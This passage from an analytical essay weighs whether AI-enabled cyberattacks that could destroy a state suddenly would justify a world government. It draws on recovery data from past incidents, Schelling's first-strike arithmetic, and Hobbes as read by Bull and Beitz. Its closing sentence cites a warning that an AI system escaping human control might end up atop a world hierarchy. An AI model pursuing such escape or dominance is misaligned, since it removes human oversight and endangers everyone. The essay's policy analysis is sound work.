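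The two American notices may be compatible. An enemy who has stored a country's encrypted messages for years might one day be able to read them, which would matter to a spy agency but wouldn't put bank accounts at immediate risk. Because nobody has named the affected methods, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would also let an attacker forge digital signatures. Forgery would be worse for a state, because the attacker might be able to imitate many companies, whereas NotPetya's makers had to break into a particular company to send false updates to its customers.

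Two teams found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the joint statement says that American laboratories are not the only ones. The disclosure is valuable because it warns defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Whole countries move more slowly. In 2025 the United States and Britain were both aiming to finish by 2035, and old equipment in power stations and factories is especially hard to update.

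If someone hostile had found the weaknesses first, there might have been no warning. Even then, a government could disconnect its most important systems, send orders by courier and ask banks to work from their own records. This would be extremely expensive, but the police and the army would still exist.

### Faster repairs and automated defence

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and sometimes get them first. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

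Finding and repairing flaws has sped up since then. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Each repair permanently removes a flaw that attackers could have used, so a thorough enough search could leave them with much less to find. But the developers can only publish the repair. The hospital or water company still has to install it, and some equipment can't go offline for long enough to do that.

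This is part of a broader argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent may shut down the working network it was supposed to protect. Suppose an automated defence checks a million events a day and wrongly treats one harmless event in 100,000 as an attack. It would then cut off ten innocent users or machines every day, which a bank could probably tolerate but a hospital might not.

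Some evidence suggests that automated defence works in simulations. Alias Robotics, a security company, reports that AI attackers always succeeded in its simulated networks when nobody was defending them, and that adding AI defenders cut the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the case. The company sells such systems, and the attackers still succeeded more than half the time in the worst case. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that the results from Zero Energy, where nobody responded to the alarms, overstate what the same models would achieve against an alert defender.

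### Keeping a state's records abroad

Estonia has prepared for the loss of its computers more carefully than most countries. It suffered weeks of attacks on government, bank and newspaper websites in 2007, and it conducts nearly all public business online, so it has few paper records to fall back on. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of its most important databases, including the population, land and business registers, in a data centre there. The site is often called a data embassy because it has protections like those of an embassy, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission.

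The copies would help most if Estonia lost its territory as well as its computers. In 1940 it lost its independence for 51 years, and Estonians later had to search old archives to prove who had owned which house or farm. With the data embassy, a government in exile would know who its citizens were and what they owned. An occupier couldn't reach these records, just as the Iraqis couldn't reach the money of Kuwait's exiled government. The Estonian government could use them to issue passports and perhaps hold elections.

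Ukraine did something similar in a hurry. Its laws required most government data to stay inside the country until February 2022, when parliament changed them about a week before the Russian invasion. Officials then copied the main registers to cloud services abroad.

Copies kept abroad don't help if the attacker can corrupt them too. For example, if a copy of Tallinn's land register in Luxembourg updates every night, it will also receive any changes an intruder has made unnoticed. The usual protection is to keep older copies offline, so that a government can restore the last one it trusts. It then has to re-enter all legitimate changes made since.

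### Has recovery become faster?

The best figures on recovery come from before AI agents were common.

| Incident | How fast the damage came | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Minutes to hours | 1 to 6 hours for electricity, months for some control systems |
| Maersk, 2017 | Hours | About 10 days for the main systems |
| Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, 2022 | About a week after the break-in | About 2 months |
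| Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, 2023 | Hours, after at least 6 months of secret access | 8 days |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days for nearly all computers |

In most of these cases the damage took hours and the recovery took days or longer. The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example because there was no attacker. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers couldn't start, and technicians had to repair many of them one by one. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

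AI should help with the analytical parts of recovery, where investigators have to work out how the attacker got in and which backups are safe. A company that reconnects its systems too early may lose them again. Alias Robotics says that in the forensic part of Locked Shields, a large international cyber-defence exercise, one of its models did in 12 hours what took a team of experts more than 48 hours. But the model's final score was 56 per cent, while the team reached 80 per cent after 72 hours.

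AI speeds up recovery less when someone has to visit a machine, replace a part or persuade a bank to reconnect. Suppose a recovery takes ten days, with four days of investigation and six of physical work. If AI makes the investigation ten times as fast, the recovery still takes 6.4 days. AI would save a larger share of the time for a company that runs everything in the cloud, where software can rebuild a server in minutes, and a smaller share for a power company whose transformers have burned out.

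No data exist on how quickly a country recovers from a nationwide cyberattack when both sides use AI agents, because no such attack has happened. Tests of AI models mostly measure whether an attacker gets in. A useful test of recovery would let the attacker destroy a simulated network, then measure how long the defenders took to restore its services. Until researchers publish such results, any claim about whether defence will keep up with attack is a guess.

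Recovering in ten days is quick enough for a country at peace, but may be too slow if the attack comes with an invasion. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army used. The army had other ways to communicate, and replacement satellite terminals from SpaceX began to arrive within days. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days and annexed it on the seventh day. If a cyberattack had disabled Kuwait's computers on the first morning, a ten-day recovery would have ended after the annexation.

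## Whether sudden destruction would justify a common sovereign

If a new weapon allowed one state to destroy another as quickly and finally as an intruder can kill someone asleep, Bull's objection to the domestic analogy would fail. States might then seem to need what Hobbes thought people need, a sovereign over all of them. That sovereign would be a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as the union of all humankind under one political authority.

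Several prominent thinkers drew this conclusion after 1945. Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, quotes Albert Einstein and the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, who both wanted states to surrender their most destructive weapons to a supranational authority. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the reasoning behind such proposals a name, the Nuclear World Government Argument. It holds that in a world with nuclear weapons, Hobbes's case for a government over individuals becomes a case for a government over states. The same reasoning would apply to any weapon that could kill a state suddenly, and it runs roughly as follows:

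1. One state can destroy another suddenly and for good.
2. Every state is therefore in danger from every other, as people are in the state of nature.
3. No state can make itself safe by its own efforts, so each has a reason to strike first.
4. All of them would be safer under a common sovereign.
5. States can create such a sovereign, and they should submit to it.

The weapon would make only the first statement true. Each of the others needs separate support.

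### Would every state be in danger from every other?

Hobbes's individuals fear everyone because even the weakest can kill the strongest. A weapon that only a few great powers own creates no such equality. In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that the spread of nuclear weapons was making states more equal and their relations more like Hobbes's state of nature. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz replied that their spread would only divide the world between a larger group of nuclear powers and many states without nuclear weapons. Gauthier also suggested that equal vulnerability to nuclear attack would be enough for the comparison, whether or not every state could launch one. Beitz answered that states aren't equally vulnerable, because some can retaliate or defend themselves much better than others.

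Beitz has been right so far that states are unequal in their power to destroy one another, since only nine of nearly 200 have nuclear weapons. If a disarming strike required a large lead in AI, states would be even less equal, because only the leading state could attempt one. Cheap AI agents that break into networks might make states more equal if small states can afford them, but no cyberattack has yet destroyed a state.

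Beitz argued that Hobbes's conclusion follows for international relations only if four conditions are met, one of which is that states have equal power. He thought the world met none of them. A weapon that could suddenly destroy a state would change some of these conditions more than others.

| Condition | Beitz's reason for rejecting it | Likely effect of a suddenly fatal weapon |
|---|---|---|
| States are the only actors | Alliances, international bodies and companies also influence what states do | Small |
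| States have roughly equal power | Some are far stronger than others | More equality, but only if weak states get the weapon too |
| States can run their internal affairs independently | Each one's prosperity depends on the others' policies | Small |
| States can't count on one another to keep rules that nobody enforces | They keep many such rules, for example on trade, post and diplomacy | Less trust in any rule about the weapon itself |

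The weapon would strengthen the Hobbesian's argument most on the last condition. A state that catches a trading partner breaking the rules can still respond a year later. If a rival could break an arms agreement and destroy the state on the same day, the rival's long record of keeping trade and postal agreements would do little to reassure it.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes never proposed a world government. Bull thinks a covenant among sovereigns did not occur to Hobbes. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), replies that Hobbes must have considered a world state, since Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole earth. Bull and Grewal could both be right, because the emperors and popes did not base their claims on an agreement among equals.

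Hobbes himself thought states differ from individuals because states protect their subjects' industry, not because they are hard to destroy. In The National Interest, Malcolm takes this to mean that the conditions which force individuals out of the state of nature don't apply to sovereigns. If he is right, Hobbes's reason could hold even when states can be destroyed suddenly. For example, Americans and Russians built houses and saved for old age through decades when missiles could have destroyed both countries within an hour.

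But people can go on working under a danger that few would willingly accept. If a state has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, a farmer can still sensibly plant a field, because the state is very likely to survive the year. Over a lifetime of 70 years, though, its chance of surviving is only about even (0.99^70). Hobbes wanted a government to prevent violent death as well as poverty, so the industry of its subjects alone does not show that a state is protecting them. Beitz also doubts Hobbes's claim about industry, and adds that even if it is true, it would make an agreement among states less urgent but not undesirable.

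Grewal's fuller explanation is that Hobbes expected well-ordered states to be peaceful abroad as well as at home. Their rulers would have little reason to fight for glory, and Hobbes compared war for profit to gambling, at which very few people succeed. States can also find out what their neighbours are planning, which people in the state of nature can't easily do. Hobbes made intelligence-gathering the first requirement of a state's defence and fortification the second, and both reduce a government's need to strike first.

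This explanation depends more than Hobbes's remark about industry does on the premise that states are not destroyed suddenly. Spies and fortresses help only if an enemy's preparations are visible and the state can survive the first blow. A weapon that gave no usable warning would remove both advantages, and even two governments with no interest in glory could then be dangerous to each other.

### Why nuclear weapons made anarchy seem more tolerable

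Bull observed in 1981 that many people saw the new vulnerability of states as a guarantee of peace. The fear of death had kept the nuclear powers armed and watching each other, like Hobbes's gladiators, without fighting. It had also led them to improvise what Hobbes called articles of peace, such as arms control agreements and rules for managing crises. They therefore had less reason to want a world government than its advocates in the 1940s had assumed.

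Rolf quotes the philosopher Marshall Cohen, who argues that nuclear powers are more like people in the state of nature because they can destroy each other's populations. The comparison still fails, because a nuclear power, unlike a murdered person, can retaliate after it has been hit. Rolf adds that a world authority would give the nuclear powers little extra security in return for much of their sovereignty. This helps to explain why the Nuclear World Government Argument went out of fashion.

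The long absence of nuclear war is decent evidence for Bull's observation, though luck may have played a part, as the false alarm of 1983 suggests. The historian Campbell Craig, whom Rolf also quotes, considers it utopian to expect deterrence to succeed forever. Bull's reply applies only to states that can retaliate. A state that had lost its nuclear forces to a disarming strike, or that could not tell who had attacked it, would be much more like Hobbes's sleeper.

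### The fear of a surprise attack

A state can have a reason to strike first even if nobody wants a war. Hobbes called striking first out of distrust "anticipation". Beitz explains that a few people who seek glory are enough to cause it, because nobody can be sure who they are.

The American economist Thomas Schelling examined the same problem in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to shoot.

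This fear becomes dangerous when it makes striking first look better than waiting. Let *a* be what a government would lose if it waited and the enemy attacked, and *b* what it would lose by striking first, including the damage from any retaliation, the hostility of other countries and the harm from a war that might never have happened. If *q* is the chance that the enemy will attack, a government that waits loses *q* × *a* on average. Striking first therefore looks better when *q* is greater than *b*/*a*.

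If *a* is 100 and *b* is 40, the government has a reason to strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely. If better targeting cuts *b* to 5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, even though the enemy is no more likely to attack than before. The threshold also falls if a surprise attack would be more destructive. If *b* stays at 40, doubling *a* from 50 to 100 lowers the threshold from 80 per cent to 40 per cent.

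Suppose that two rival governments each normally put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent, and that a faulty radar leads one of them to raise its estimate to 10 per cent. If its threshold for striking first is 40 per cent, it can wait for better information, but if the threshold is 5 per cent, it has a reason to strike. In the second case, the other government has a reason to worry even if its own radar shows nothing. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that its rival has had such a false alarm, it should put the chance of an attack at about 12 per cent. That is also above the 5 per cent threshold, so both governments now have a reason to attack, although neither wanted a war.

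Leaders act on the figures they believe, which may be wrong. Suppose advisers tell a president that a first strike would lead to losses of 5, when the weapons that survived it would raise those losses to 90. The president may then start a disastrous war because of a 6 per cent chance of being attacked. Fear of sudden destruction can therefore do great harm even if no weapon can destroy a state suddenly.

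The calculation leaves out an important reason to wait, which is that a government that waits can still strike later. This option is valuable when warning time is long, because most false alarms are discovered before anyone has to act, but it is worth very little if there would be no further warning before an attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to the competition between the United States and China. They argue that even unjustified fears of an AI-assisted first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead, and both may think they would win.

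In the same paper, Rendall and colleagues consider preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. They see reasons to doubt that a state would start one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely risky, which makes *b* very large. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

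### Remedies short of a sovereign

A common sovereign could reduce the danger by punishing attackers, which would lower *q*, but other measures can reduce it too. Submarines that an enemy can't find increase *b*, the loss from striking first. If *b* rose to 90, a government would need to be at least 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first looked better than waiting. Direct communication between leaders can stop a false alarm from raising *q*, and hardened shelters or spare power equipment can lower *a*.

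Hobbes recommended some cooperation of this sort. Malcolm's chapter *Hobbes's Theory of International Relations* (2002) argues that Hobbes's theory left room for international law and gave states several reasons to work together. Hobbes approved of defensive alliances, which he called "profitable for the time they last". They are temporary and no sovereign enforces them, but they may be enough to discourage an attack.

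Beitz adds that the inequality of states can help here. In Hobbes's state of nature, anyone who shows restraint first is left open to attack, but a strong state can often do so without serious danger. The United States could, for example, give up launching on warning, because its submarines could still retaliate. A small nuclear power with only a few exposed missiles would take a much greater risk by doing the same.

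Fear of sudden destruction therefore justifies a sovereign only if measures like these can't reduce the danger to a tolerable level. They might fail if AI made every nuclear force easy to find, or if nobody could verify an agreement about AI. The nuclear powers haven't yet agreed on how much time a human decision should take, so they are far from having exhausted the alternatives to a sovereign.

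### Would people be safer under one government?

One can argue for a world government without comparing states to people. In Hobbes's theory, states are valuable because they protect individuals, so a consistent follower of Hobbes should prefer a single government if it could protect individuals better than nearly 200 separate ones can. Beitz's four conditions don't apply to this argument. But it depends on a comparison of risks, and a world government would bring risks of its own.

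A common sovereign would also be a single target. Suppose each of 100 states has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, while a world government would have a 0.1 per cent chance. A typical person would be ten times less likely to see their government collapse in a given year under the world government. But when one of the 100 states collapses, the other 99 can help to restore it, as foreign armies restored Kuwait. The world government would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of collapsing within a century, and if it did, everyone would lose its protection at once and nobody outside could help.

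A world government could reduce this risk by keeping its leaders in different places and letting regional governments carry on without it. But those governments would need armed forces to keep order on their own, and so would begin to endanger one another again. Bull similarly argues that if all states gave up their armies but kept enough police to maintain order, the size of each country's police force would start to matter to its neighbours.

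Weapons that could suddenly destroy a state would still exist under a world government. Someone in that government would control them, or at least know how to build them, and a faction that seized them could threaten everyone else. Bull thinks Hobbes considered civil war more terrible than war between states, and under a world government every war would be a civil war. If the government were cruel, people would also have no other country to flee to.

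### Agreement or conquest

Hobbes thought people could create a sovereign either by agreeing to set one up or by submitting to a conqueror in return for protection. Agreement is hard to explain even among individuals, because it takes cooperation to create the power that is supposed to make cooperation safe. Beitz asks who could rationally justify taking the first step. A weapon that could suddenly destroy a state would make that step more dangerous, because a state that disarmed early could be destroyed before the new sovereign was strong enough to protect it. Bull adds that people form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, but humankind as a whole has no outside enemy.

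Rolf's best example of an agreement is the European Coal and Steel Community. After two world wars, six countries, including France and West Germany, put industries they needed to make weapons under a common High Authority. Rolf thinks they acted from much the same fear as Hobbes's individuals. The example is encouraging, but the High Authority had no army, and the United States was protecting its members from the Soviet Union. Rolf does not expect the world as a whole to follow.

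The political scientist Alexander Wendt is more confident that states will accept a common authority. "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), his article discussed by Rolf, argues in part that increasingly destructive weapons will give states a security reason to hand them over to such an authority. Wendt expects weak states to push for this and strong states to be the main obstacle, because they are relatively safe. A weapon that could suddenly destroy even the strongest state would remove one reason for their reluctance. But if only the strongest state had the weapon, that state would have even less reason to give it up. Wendt's argument also concerns the long run, so it offers little help to a government that fears an attack within the next few years.

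Conquest could create a world government without requiring states to trust one another. Bull points out that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist such a government. If a new Alexander defeated every other ruler and offered protection, people would seem bound by Hobbes's theory to submit, because their own governments could no longer protect them.

A successful disarming strike could put one country in Alexander's position. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn the anarchy of states into a hierarchy, and that an AI system that escaped human control might end up at the top.
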